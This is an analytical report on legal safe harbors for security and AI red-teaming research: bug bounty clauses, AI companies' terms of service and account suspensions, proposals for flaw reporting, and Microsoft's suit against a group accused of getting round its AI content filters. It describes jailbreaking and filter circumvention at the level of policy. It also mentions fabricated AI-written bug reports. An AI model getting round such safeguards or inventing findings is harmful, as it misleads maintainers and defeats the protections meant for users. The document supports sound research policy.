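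A company's promise not to sue doesn't bind other companies either. Suppose a shop invites people to test its website, which includes a chatbot built on another company's model and runs on rented servers. The shop can waive its own claims but not those of the model's developer or the server company. GitHub can't bind third parties, but in its safe harbor terms it promises to share a researcher's name with them only if the researcher agrees in writing.

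GitHub's clause names the CFAA, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and a California statute, so it may be little help to a researcher abroad who is charged under her own country's law. The disclose.io collection, *dioterms*, includes regional versions for this reason, but an organization still can't decide what is a crime in another country.

### Why a researcher turned down $30,000

In late August 2017, the Chinese drone maker DJI announced a bounty of $100 to $30,000 per flaw. SecurityWeek's *Drone Maker DJI, Researcher Quarrel Over Bug Bounty Program* reports that DJI did not specify which systems were in scope. Kevin Finisterre, a researcher who specializes in drones, found that DJI had accidentally published keys to its cloud storage on GitHub. The storage held flight logs and customers' passports and driver's licences. *DJI Data Security Debacle Ensues from Bug Bounty Program* (Lillian,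 2017) reports that DJI told Finisterre its servers were in scope. After he sent a 31-page report, DJI told him he had earned the maximum reward.

Almost a month later, DJI sent Finisterre an agreement he had to sign to get the money. He thought it offered researchers no protection, limited his freedom of speech and threatened his right to work. The Next Web's *Researcher informs drone maker DJI about bugs, gets called a ‘hacker’* (2017) adds that the agreement would have barred him from exploiting any flaw he found, which could have made such flaws impossible to discover and report. While he negotiated with a DJI representative in the United States, the company's lawyers in China warned him that he might face charges under the CFAA. His own lawyers called the agreement "extremely risky". He gave up the money and published his account.

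DJI disputed this version, saying that its lawyers had sent only a draft letter about unauthorized use of the data, that it had kept negotiating for several weeks, and that Finisterre had threatened the company. DJI had already paid nearly a dozen other researchers who accepted its terms. SecurityWeek found the security community divided. Some people argued that the agreement was reasonable and that Finisterre should not have accessed customers' data.

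The terms drove away one researcher, while about a dozen others stayed. DJI still got Finisterre's report, because he had sent it before he saw the agreement, but the company lost any say over publication and may have lost some later reports. It then published a fuller description of the scope but kept "sole discretion" over what it would disclose. Elazari's talk showed that by August 2018 DJI's policy also granted "authorized access" under the CFAA and waived copyright claims. It is unclear whether the better terms brought in more researchers.

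### HackerOne's clause for AI research

HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on January 20, 2026. The two clauses differ in several ways.

| | Gold Standard (2022) | AI research clause (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Protected activity | Accessing a computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction | Accessing or using an AI system for good-faith testing, evaluation, investigation or correction |
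| What the researcher looks for | A security flaw or vulnerability | A potential flaw, vulnerability or "unintended outcome" |
| Terms of service | The company waives conflicting restrictions | The company grants an exemption "on a limited basis" |
| Main condition | A good-faith effort to follow the programme's rules | The researcher reports the work to the company |
| Help if someone else sues | The company makes the researcher's good faith known | The same, if the researcher asks and the company has the information |

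The most important change is the phrase "unintended outcome", which should protect a tester who finds, for example, that a tutoring chatbot encourages children to skip meals. The AI clause also omits the word "solely", which had worried critics when it appeared in the Justice Department's 2022 policy.

HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* also gives examples of conduct that may fall outside the protection, such as withholding findings until someone pays, doing unnecessary damage, copying out sensitive data, or duplicating the AI system to build a competing product. These conditions would burden an extortionist or a rival much more than an ordinary tester.

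In other respects the AI clause is narrower. Because it covers research "reported to us", a tester who finds nothing worth reporting may not know whether it protects her. Adopting the clause doesn't expand a programme's scope, so a company that lists only its website may still not have authorized tests of its chatbot. Neither clause includes an explicit promise to keep a researcher's account open, which academics have separately asked AI companies to make.

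It is hard to tell which companies have adopted the AI clause. HackerOne's announcement listed well-known customers, including Anthropic and Goldman Sachs, but did not name any adopters, and HackerOne does not appear to have published a list since. New programmes get the Gold Standard by default but have to opt in to the AI clause. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment for *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (Johnson, 2026).

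HackerOne calls the older clause "widely adopted", but pwnkit found it on only 171 of the 590 programmes, or 29%. The others may still protect researchers, since some companies write their own clauses.

Few outsiders have assessed the AI clause. In MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*, technology analyst Rob Enderle welcomed it because bias, privacy leaks and bypassed safety features often don't fit older frameworks. He also expected it to shield security firms from much of the liability if something went wrong, which seems too optimistic because a company that adopts the clause gives up only its own claims.

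*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) provides independent evidence of a gap in AI companies' policies. It found that 16% of vendors specified which AI problems they would accept reports about, 44% did not mention AI, and 39% either dismissed AI-related reports or had no way to receive them. Vendors and researchers concentrated on technical flaws, although most incidents involved harmful content. The clause would help with those incidents if the companies responsible for them adopted it.

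### The flood of reports at curl

Bug bounties can attract people who have found nothing, which adds to the problem of legal threats driving away people who have found real flaws. The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations. According to *The pressure* and earlier posts on daniel.haxx.se, the blog of curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, the project opened its bounty in April 2019, confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid researchers more than $100,000 in total. But low-quality reports written with AI began to accumulate in late 2024, and the project ended the bounty on January 31, 2026.

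| Period | Reward | Reports that were real vulnerabilities | Number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Yes | More than 15% | |
| 2025 | Yes | Below 5% | More than double earlier years |
| From March 2026 | No | 15–16% or slightly more | About double 2025 |

The team had to read about seven reports to find one real vulnerability when 15% of reports were valid, and 20 when 5% were. One report in May 2025 included a convincing demonstration of an attack, but the function it described did not exist and the output from the debugging tool was fake. Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI* that curl's rewards ranged from $500 to $10,000. Even a 1% chance of the smallest reward is worth $5, which may be enough for someone who can produce a report in minutes and loses nothing if it is wrong.

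The evidence is mixed on whether ending the bounty caused the recovery in quality. In early February Stenberg posted that ending it "may not make much difference", but reports had fallen substantially by the end of the month. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no meaningful rise in reports, while at Stenberg's talk a member of a project that had never offered a bounty described a 600% increase. Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied "we changed nothing, the tooling changed" when someone asked why quality had improved so suddenly in March.

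Almost every report to curl now involves AI, but most are very good, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). The project offered no money but expected to publish its thirtieth vulnerability of 2026 before the middle of the year, compared with 87 in almost seven years of the bounty. It evidently did not need to pay to attract useful reports, at least once AI had made them easier to produce.

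The problem then became the number of good reports. More than one arrived each day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. daniel.haxx.se's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the project would accept no vulnerability reports from July 1 until August 3. Careful researchers had to wait to report what they found, while attackers could keep using the same tools. Stenberg concluded in daniel.haxx.se's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the break had gone fine. The risk was probably modest, since curl's most recent high-severity vulnerability dated from October 2023.

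### How programmes screen reporters

Before ending the bounty, curl asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. Brockmeier reports that this worked for three or four submissions before people stopped admitting it. Banning offenders did little because they could open new accounts, and public ridicule helped only somewhat. Stenberg has since asked for tools that limit how often people can report, set a minimum account age and take account of past behaviour. All of these make it harder for newcomers to report real flaws.

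Stenberg rejected charging a fee. In theory, a $10 fee would turn the careless reporter's expected gain of $5 into a loss of $5, while someone sure of a $500 reward would still gain $490. But international payments are complicated, and a fee would deter some people with real findings. Now that curl pays no rewards, a fee would mean charging volunteers for their help.

According to pwnkit, HackerOne introduced penalties for misusing AI in May 2026. Misuse includes invented details, missing proof and sending large numbers of poor reports. A first offence brings a final warning, a second a 12-month suspension and a third a permanent ban. Judging testers by the quality of their reports is fairer to careful ones than asking how they wrote the reports, because careful testers can check their findings before submitting them.

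The rules on automated testing are less clear. Using keyword searches, pwnkit, which has a commercial interest in more permissive rules, estimated that 131 of the 590 programmes banned it, 198 discouraged or limited it, 259 didn't mention it and two explicitly allowed it. A researcher who runs an AI agent against one of the 259 can't be sure that she is following the rules, and the Gold Standard protects only researchers who follow them.

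Some programmes put careful tools at a disadvantage. pwnkit found 23 paid programmes whose machine-readable scope listed nothing that a tool could use, although the written policy described real targets. A tool that obeys the list skips these programmes, while a less careful one guesses and submits reports anyway.

### Testing without an invitation

Some people report flaws to organizations that have not invited reports. In October 2022, four computer science students in Malta told the company FreeHour about flaws in its timetable app. The students gave it 90 days to fix the flaws and asked whether they might qualify for a bounty. According to *Research Threats*, FreeHour said lawyers had advised it to tell the police because of the deadline and the mention of payment. Police searched the homes of three of the students. A publication deadline and a question about payment would have been routine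 in a bounty programme.

Independent researchers can try to negotiate their own safe harbor. NYU Engelberg Center's *Leading Cybersecurity NGO and NYU TLP Clinic Collaborate to Improve* describes an agreement that law students drafted for researchers to use when they report a flaw. The agreement depends on the cooperation of the organization receiving the report, which independent researchers rarely got in Gamero-Garrido and colleagues' experiment.

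Elazari's talk cites a 2015 survey in which 60% of the 414 researchers who responded saw the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. In practice, 92% generally did coordinate with vendors, and those who had sometimes chosen another route mostly blamed poor communication. A safe harbor might reduce the fear of legal action, but it would not fix poor communication.

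Attackers have no use for promises not to sue. According to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, criminals don't wait for bounty programmes to start or benefit from joining them. A safe harbor can therefore bring back cautious testers without helping attackers much, as long as the company can still act against people who abuse it.

According to Cyber Daily, vulnerability reports across GitHub quadrupled in the first three months of 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, and the number of people submitting them more than doubled. There was no comparable change in the law, so this is evidence against the idea that legal fear is shrinking security research as a whole. But much of the software on GitHub is open source, so researchers can test their own copies without anyone's permission. Someone who tests jailbreaks on a company's hosted chatbot can't do that, and if the company's bounty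 excludes jailbreaks, its safe harbor may not protect her.

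## AI companies' terms of service and the proposed safe harbor

A company that has promised not to sue a researcher can still end her project by closing her account. Its usage policy lists prohibited uses of the model, and violating that policy also breaches the terms of service. Trying to make a chatbot produce hate speech is therefore normally a breach, even if the user is only testing whether it will.

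In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies for two promises, not to sue good-faith researchers and not to suspend them. The 23 authors drew partly on their own experience of testing AI models.

### Seven companies' policies in early 2024

At least six of the seven developers the paper compared (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney) had terms of service that prohibited much of what AI red teamers do, including jailbreaking.

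| Company | Legal protection for outside testers | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave users reasons | Let users appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Google | None recorded | No | Partly | No |
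| Cohere | No safe harbor, but it allowed adversarial tests | No | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

The entry for Google is uncertain because the paper's text mentions a Google safe harbor that its table does not record. None of the seven companies did all three of these things: explain its enforcement, give reasons and allow appeals.

Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether someone had acted in good faith. A tester who followed every rule still couldn't know beforehand whether she was protected, since the company could decide after reading her report. In late January 2024, after seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its protection to "academic model safety research" but left the scope somewhat unclear. Cohere made no promise about lawsuits but let people attack its model if they reported any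 prohibited output immediately and used it only to document the result.

The comparison left out xAI, and company rules have changed since. For example, OpenAI's safety bounty of March 2026 pays for some prompt injections but excludes jailbreaks. A test outside a bounty's scope may still be allowed, but the tester has to rely on the company's general terms.

### Who lost their accounts

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't tell how many people lost accounts or what they had typed.

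They did describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of the 23 authors. Southen found that Midjourney's image generator had what a January 2024 article in IEEE Spectrum called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop people from signing up again.

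Midjourney's terms also warned that if a user knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". A researcher can hardly show that a model copies protected images without making it produce some. Meta's licence for Llama 2, a model anyone could download, ended a user's rights if the user relied on the model's output in intellectual property litigation.

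Longpre's team and their colleagues described several ways these risks shaped their work. Many waited for someone else to try a kind of test first, then copied its limits. Some chose milder attacks, or tested text rather than more shocking images. Others shared results only with close contacts, so the companies and the public might learn of a flaw late. The team acknowledges that these informal discussions left out anyone who had been put off testing altogether.

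Research on attacks against AI models evidently continued despite the terms. The same paper lists about 20 such studies, most of them from 2023, and says OpenAI often enforced its usage policy loosely. But a researcher who has seen others go unpunished still has no promise that the company will treat her the same way.

### What each side would promise

The legal half of the proposal resembles the safe harbor clauses in bug bounties, but it would cover any output that the usage policy prohibits, not just security flaws.

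The proposed safe harbor differs from the Meta and Anthropic policies mainly in that the company could not be the only judge of good faith. A researcher would qualify by following published rules and would have to be able to justify her conduct in court. Criminal law would still apply, so Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments provide their own protection for testing whether models produce illegal material.

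In return, researchers would accept several duties:

- They would test only the systems that the company had listed.
- They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.
- They would not disrupt services, destroy data or harm other users.
- They would not deliberately open other people's data. If a flaw exposed some, they would stop, report it immediately and delete every copy.

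The last duty would help the researcher whose email assistant produced details of a stranger's biopsy. She would know to report them, but she would have to stop before finding out whether they were real.

The technical half would commit the company to "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, even if the results were against its interests. One way to do this is to give a university or nonprofit its own access keys, which it would pass on to researchers it trusted. The company could trace any misuse to that organization, which would be responsible for it. The University of Michigan already acts as a go-between for researchers who want social media data from Meta. Longpre and colleagues suggested starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that shares computing resources with researchers. They also noted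 that a company could undermine the arrangement by accepting only a few partners.

The alternative is to review suspensions afterwards. An appendix to the paper combines the two approaches. The researcher registers her name, institution, access key, topics and timetable before she starts. If the company's monitoring flags her account, staff look for the registration and may suspend her if they find none. If they find one, they check whether she belongs to a recognized institution, whether her prompts match her plan, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules. The company may still suspend her if it has concerns, but it must explain why to her institution. She can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who decides within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

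This version could exclude the people who need it most. Neither an artist such as Southen nor the cannabis farm worker whom Inie and colleagues interviewed about jailbreaks might belong to a recognized research institution. Academics would gain protection beyond what their universities already provide, while independent testers would be as exposed as before.

### Why a company might keep its discretion

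An attacker can claim to be a researcher, and the company sees only the prompts. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part of a technical safe harbor is telling researchers from attackers without much burden on developers.

Supporters of the proposed safe harbor reply that protection should depend on conduct, judged afterwards. An attacker who exploits a flaw or sells it has broken the rules and can't claim protection, so the company can still sue or suspend that person. This argument is convincing for lawsuits, which a company can bring months later with the evidence in front of it, but less convincing for suspensions. A model answers within seconds, so if the company leaves a suspicious account open while it investigates, it can't take back the answers the account receives in the meantime.

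Registration deals with this problem by doing some of the checking before the test. But the scheme then depends heavily on who the researcher is, whereas the legal promise depends on what the researcher does. That may be unavoidable when protecting accounts. This difference may also explain why the legal promise has been easier to obtain. OpenAI widened its legal protection after reading the draft, while HackerOne's 2026 clause for AI research still includes no explicit promise about accounts.

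Publication creates a separate risk, since anyone can copy a working jailbreak from a paper and try it on other models. The proposal addresses this with the confidentiality period. That suits flaws a company can fix in 90 days, but some jailbreaks reflect weaknesses that nobody knows how to remove. Transluce's more flexible rule lets it withhold some of the exact attack text, along with details that would mainly help malicious actors, especially when the model is downloadable and its developer can't patch every copy. A company could ask for similar restraint without forbidding the test itself.

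Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and Longpre and colleagues admitted that this becomes harder as more people get access. They believed the benefits would outweigh any added misuse, but they had not measured either. In their appendix, they called for "more robust engagement with counterarguments" and for empirical work on the trade-offs.

### Reporting a flaw that several models share

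*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 authors, addresses what happens after someone finds a flaw. According to Longpre and Appel's summary of the paper, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, many researchers never reported the flaws they found, or told one developer but not others whose models had the same problem.

The paper proposes a standard report that identifies the system, gives the times of the tests, explains how to reproduce the flaw and names the policy it violates. For bad outputs, the report should also state how often they occur. A single screenshot can't show whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 3 of 100 attempts or in 90, and the two cases need different responses.

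The proposed safe harbor includes legal language for companies to adopt. A company would refrain from legal action if there was no evidence that the researcher had broken its rules. It would therefore need some evidence against her, whereas under a "sole discretion" clause she has to hope that the company believes her. Longpre and Appel point out that without such protection, terms banning "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can deter people, since a broad reading of either phrase could cover ordinary testing.

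Developers would also accept anonymous reports and run flaw bounties, which extend bug bounties to safety and trustworthiness problems. Anonymity may be hard to preserve, because a report that gives exact prompts and times could let the company find the account in its logs. So a worried researcher would still need the company's promise not to suspend her.

The last proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports of flaws and pass them to everyone affected, including the companies that supply data, build models or host them. An outsider often can't tell which products use a particular model, so publishing a flaw after one company has fixed it may expose another company's customers. The center could notify everyone affected before publication, much as CERT/CC does for ordinary software. People who don't know where to report a flaw could also send it there.

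*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supported a safe harbor and repeated the argument that terms of service suppress research. It relied on earlier work for that claim, including the 2024 proposal's open letter, so it is stronger evidence of the idea's growing influence than of the claim itself.

### Evaluators who work by agreement

Companies can also give selected outsiders permission in advance. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how its member companies use outside assessors "where appropriate". Advance permission largely settles whether a test is allowed, but the company decides when to invite scrutiny and how deep it should go.

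The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organizations that Transluce founded and chairs, tries to keep such work independent. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The company being evaluated must not control the evaluator's organization or finances. The evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest and publish a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. Transluce's policy follows AEF-1 because of this last requirement.

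The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites Transluce, the AI evaluator METR and the biosecurity organization SecureBio as early adopters of the standard. Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to that of its senior staff. The letter asks companies to protect them from retaliatory lawsuits, limit non-disclosure agreements, and arrange funding that would continue after an unflattering report. It describes embedding as a complement to wider access for independent researchers, whom these protections would not cover.

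Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has serious loopholes. Its employment question covers only staff who "simultaneously" work for the company or its direct competitors, so someone who left the company last month or is discussing a job there can truthfully answer no. According to Bak-Coleman, METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic recorded "No" although one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. By contrast, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

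Another gap concerns assessors with financial ties to a competitor. OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow the arrangement. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

Bak-Coleman's most relevant objection is that AEF-1 can't remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back. That hope gives a company some of the power it has over an ordinary account holder. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends writing a legal safe harbor into the agreement between the company and the evaluator, but it also lists terms for revoking access among the possible security measures. A company needs some power to revoke access in case an evaluator leaks its secrets, so the agreement has to specify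 when the company may do so. Otherwise, the evaluator faces the same uncertainty as anyone else.

### Test accounts under false names

A researcher without an invitation may want an account that doesn't identify her, either because she lost her first account or because she wants to see how a chatbot treats a user who claims to be 14. Social media researchers often create fictional users, known as sock puppets, for similar reasons. Xiao and colleagues cite a study that used eight sock puppets to examine what Twitter showed different people.

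The federal wire fraud statute is the most far-reaching US fraud law. Prosecutors have to prove an intent to defraud and a material deception, meaning one that matters to the victim. The defendant must have used interstate communication, which some courts infer from internet use alone. The scheme must also be one that would deprive the victim of money or property if it succeeded.

A researcher can meet the property requirement without making any money. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that confidential business information can count as property. The case involved a journalist who leaked forthcoming news stories to investors.

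A researcher banned by an AI company might sign up again under a false name, pay the monthly fee and get the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. Even if the CFAA and Section 1201 don't apply to her, prosecutors bringing a wire fraud case could argue that the false name was material because the company would otherwise have refused her an account, and that the instructions were confidential business information.

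She would have a better defence if she had done nothing more than record how the chatbot answered questions about suicide. The company received its fee, and courts disagree about whether a seller who gets the payment it expected has been defrauded merely because it would have refused to deal with that buyer. She could also cite *Desnick v. ABC*, in which a federal appeals court rejected a civil fraud claim over a hidden-camera investigation of an eye clinic. The court reasoned that a scheme to expose bad practices "is not a fraudulent scheme". But Xiao and colleagues warn that courts have treated undercover journalists inconsistently, so she couldn't be sure this reasoning would protect her.

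The risk has some precedent, since prosecutors added wire fraud to the charges against Aaron Swartz partly because he had concealed his identity. But Swartz was not testing security, and Xiao and colleagues don't describe fraud charges against researchers as common.

Companies could reduce researchers' legal risk by openly allowing test accounts. If a researcher registered under her real name and the company let her use fictional users within the test, she would not be deceiving it about who she was. The 2024 registration scheme would therefore protect her from some legal risk as well as from suspension. An unregistered researcher who loses her account must either give up or take a new legal risk to continue.

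### Losing an account or facing a lawsuit

Several of the researchers who proposed the safe harbor in 2024 argue, in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the risk of losing an account may be enough to dissuade a researcher who also needs it for other projects. In the earlier example, a tester gains $5,000 from a report and loses $100,000 if the company sues. If she puts the chance of a lawsuit at 2%, her expected loss is $2,000. Suppose she also sees a 35% chance of losing her account, which would set back another project at a cost of $10,000. That adds $3,500 to her expected loss, bringing it to $5,500, which is more than she would gain, so she gives up.

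| What the company promises | Expected loss from a lawsuit | Expected loss from suspension | Does she report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,000 | $3,500 | No |
| Not to sue | $0 | $3,500 | Yes |
| Not to suspend | $2,000 | $0 | Yes |

In this example, losing the account is her larger worry, but either promise alone would bring her back. As the NTIA argued about copyright, removing a legal threat can help even when the terms still forbid a test. If she depended more on the account, so that losing it would cost her $20,000, the expected loss from suspension would be $7,000 and a promise not to sue would not change her decision.

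An attacker with no other project on the account would lose much less from a suspension. If replacing the account cost $300, a 35% chance of suspension would mean an expected loss of $105. Suspension hurts people with legitimate work the most, so it causes more adverse selection than its mildness suggests. But it can interrupt an attack in progress, which a lawsuit rarely does, so companies have good reason to keep using it.

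Researchers' choice of models is suggestive but mixed evidence that they avoid the risk of suspension. Longpre and colleagues observed that most outside research on AI flaws used Meta's Llama models or OpenAI's. Llama was popular partly because researchers could run their own copies and didn't risk losing an account. Yet many also tested OpenAI's models, despite that risk, because they were powerful, widely used and easy to access. Llama also let researchers examine a model's internal workings, so its popularity doesn't show how much they feared suspension.

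Legal threats can stop research even when losing an account isn't the main concern. The 2024 proposal cites a 2023 Ars Technica report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X because they feared Elon Musk might sue them. The proposal gives no comparable count of people who stopped testing an AI model because they feared a lawsuit or a closed account.

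## Whether the law deters attackers

Unclear rules cause adverse selection only if they deter attackers less than they deter researchers. Companies and police do use anti-hacking laws against attackers, sometimes with visible results. On December 19, 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of using stolen customer credentials to get into its AI image service. Some had allegedly sold that access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139.

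### The Storm-2139 suit

The judge let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). The court papers became public on January 10, 2025. In late February, Microsoft named four alleged developers, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

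Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims.

| Law | What Microsoft alleges |
|---|---|
| CFAA | Access without authorization that caused damage and loss |
| Section 1201 (two claims) | Getting past the controls on Microsoft's software, and trafficking in tools for doing so |
| Federal racketeering law | Running a criminal enterprise through wire fraud and the use of stolen credentials |
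| Federal trademark law | Distributing harmful images whose hidden data named Microsoft as their source |
| Virginia law (two claims) | Interfering with Microsoft's computers and with its customers' contracts |

Microsoft relied on several of the laws that researchers worry about. To meet the CFAA's $5,000 threshold, it counted the months its staff and outside lawyers had spent on the investigation. Under Section 1201, it claimed $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 violations, or $500,000 to $6.25 million for each of the two claims.

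Contract law, the risk that Park and Thomas's interviewees named most often, mattered less in Microsoft's lawsuit. Microsoft quoted terms that forbid customers to "work around any technical limitations" but did not sue for breach of them. The defendants had allegedly used other people's accounts, so they may never have accepted the terms.

### Would narrower laws have protected the group?

The suit is a strong argument for broad laws because it let Microsoft do things it could not have done with only a right to close accounts. Microsoft sued before it knew anyone's name, seized a website within about three weeks and used the court process to identify people on three continents.

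But the main allegation rests on a clear part of the law. Using a stolen key is unauthorized access even on the narrow reading of the CFAA, and a defence for good-faith research would not cover people who sell stolen access. Even if courts stopped counting investigation costs towards the $5,000 threshold, Microsoft could probably still sue, because it says the services the group took were worth more than that.

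The Section 1201 claims are less certain. Microsoft argues that the group circumvented a lock by getting around Microsoft's content filters. Four months earlier, the Register of Copyrights had found that jailbreak prompts were unlikely to count as circumvention. A ruling for Microsoft could worry researchers who rely on that finding, but it might not extend to ordinary prompts, because Microsoft alleges that the group used "technical means". The claim about stolen keys could also fail, because most district courts hold that entering valid credentials does not bypass a lock.

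Broad laws would matter more against a group that paid for its own accounts and produced the same images with prompts alone. After *Van Buren*, the group's bad purpose would not count against it under the CFAA, and the legal status of its prompts would be uncertain. Microsoft could close the accounts and sue for breach of contract, but might find it harder to get a court order to seize a website. Legislators who want to keep the broad reading for such cases could still add a defence for good-faith research.

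### What the group did next

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that people in the group's online channels reacted to the suit by speculating about who the unnamed defendants were, and that some turned on each other. Suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame somebody else, while others posted the lawyers' personal details and photographs. Microsoft cites these reactions as evidence of "a powerful deterrent impact".

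The reactions show that some members were frightened, but not that they stopped. Microsoft's complaint gives more credit to the company's cancellation of the stolen credentials. It says the group would otherwise have kept using them after September 2024, and would probably start again if it obtained more. It also alleges that the scheme continued in some form until at least January 2025, when the suit became public. There appears to be no public record of a final judgment or an arrest since then.

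Such cases can end without the defendants ever appearing. In an earlier Microsoft suit against two unidentified people, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) granted a permanent injunction and a default judgment, which courts give when defendants don't respond. An injunction can help a company take over web addresses, but it does little to punish people the court never identifies.

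Cancelling access may not be enough either. The law blog internetcases describes a May 2026 ruling in New York against another group, which sold digital certificates and used forged government IDs to pass identity checks. Microsoft had revoked more than 200 of the certificates in October 2025, but the group kept operating, which the court took as a reason to step in.

Other criminals kept using AI after the Storm-2139 suit. *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud* (Kapko, 2026) describes a popular phishing service that used AI at every stage of its attacks until Microsoft and its partners disrupted it in September 2026. This is only weak evidence against deterrence, because a single lawsuit could hardly have deterred everyone.

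### Deterred, delayed or displaced

An attacker under legal pressure may quit, pause, or switch to another tool or target. Total attacks would stay down in the first case, recover in the second, and perhaps barely change in the third. Researchers have tested this mainly with denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Sensors around the internet can count many of these attacks.

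Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime deterrence and international legislation*, examined attacks recorded in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. They estimated that enforcing the Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty, reduced attacks by at least 11.8%, but found no similar effect in countries that had opted out of its provisions on international cooperation. They also found that some attacks shifted elsewhere, and concluded that attackers respond to incentives and choose their targets strategically.

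Later studies looked at "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for around $10 to $20 a month. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, modelled how many attacks to expect each week from June 2016 to April 2019, given the season and the long-term trend. They then looked for periods when attacks fell well below that level. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, used similar models and four sets of attack data to study two later waves of police seizures, shown in the last two rows of the table.

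| Event | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, bans booter adverts (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentences a man over the vDOS booter (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, a large booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentences a man over the Mirai attack network (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |
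| Police seize 49 addresses and arrest seven people (December 2022) | 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 more addresses (May 2023) | No clear change | |

These effects are large but brief, and they may be overestimates. Collier and colleagues identified drops in attacks first and then looked for events to match them, which makes coincidental matches more likely. Other well-publicized court cases had no consistent effect. Attacks often drop around Christmas anyway, so Vu and colleagues treat their estimate for December 2022 as an upper bound.

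Attacks changed differently across countries after the Webstresser seizure, which makes coincidence less plausible. They fell in the United States and several European countries, but there was no statistically clear change in Russia. Collier and colleagues link the Russian result to the country's approach to extradition. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

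The longest fall in attacks followed a ban by a private forum, whose owner had just spoken by phone with an FBI agent. Yue, Wang and Hui, in *See No Evil, Hear No Evil*, found that a 1% increase in discussion of denial-of-service attacks on the same forum reduced attacks by 0.032% to 0.122%. The ban may therefore have worked because it removed adverts rather than discussion. If so, a law that discourages researchers from discussing flaws openly might do little to reduce attacks.

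### Who left the market

The December 2022 seizures took down 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-three never came back. Two of their operators openly gave up, offering their web addresses and code for sale or looking for freelance work, and the others left quietly. The remaining 25 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in May 2023 also returned.

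Nearly half of these sellers quit, so enforcement does stop some attackers. About a quarter of the researchers in the 2017 survey had ever changed or dropped a project after fearing legal action. The two figures measure very different things, because the police had just taken down the sellers' websites, while most of the researchers had only worried about what might happen.

The sellers' departure had little lasting effect because their customers still wanted attacks. The booters that returned drew 80–90% fewer visitors, yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took over the business or that customers found other methods. A researcher who drops a project usually has no paying customers, so others may have less reason to take it over.

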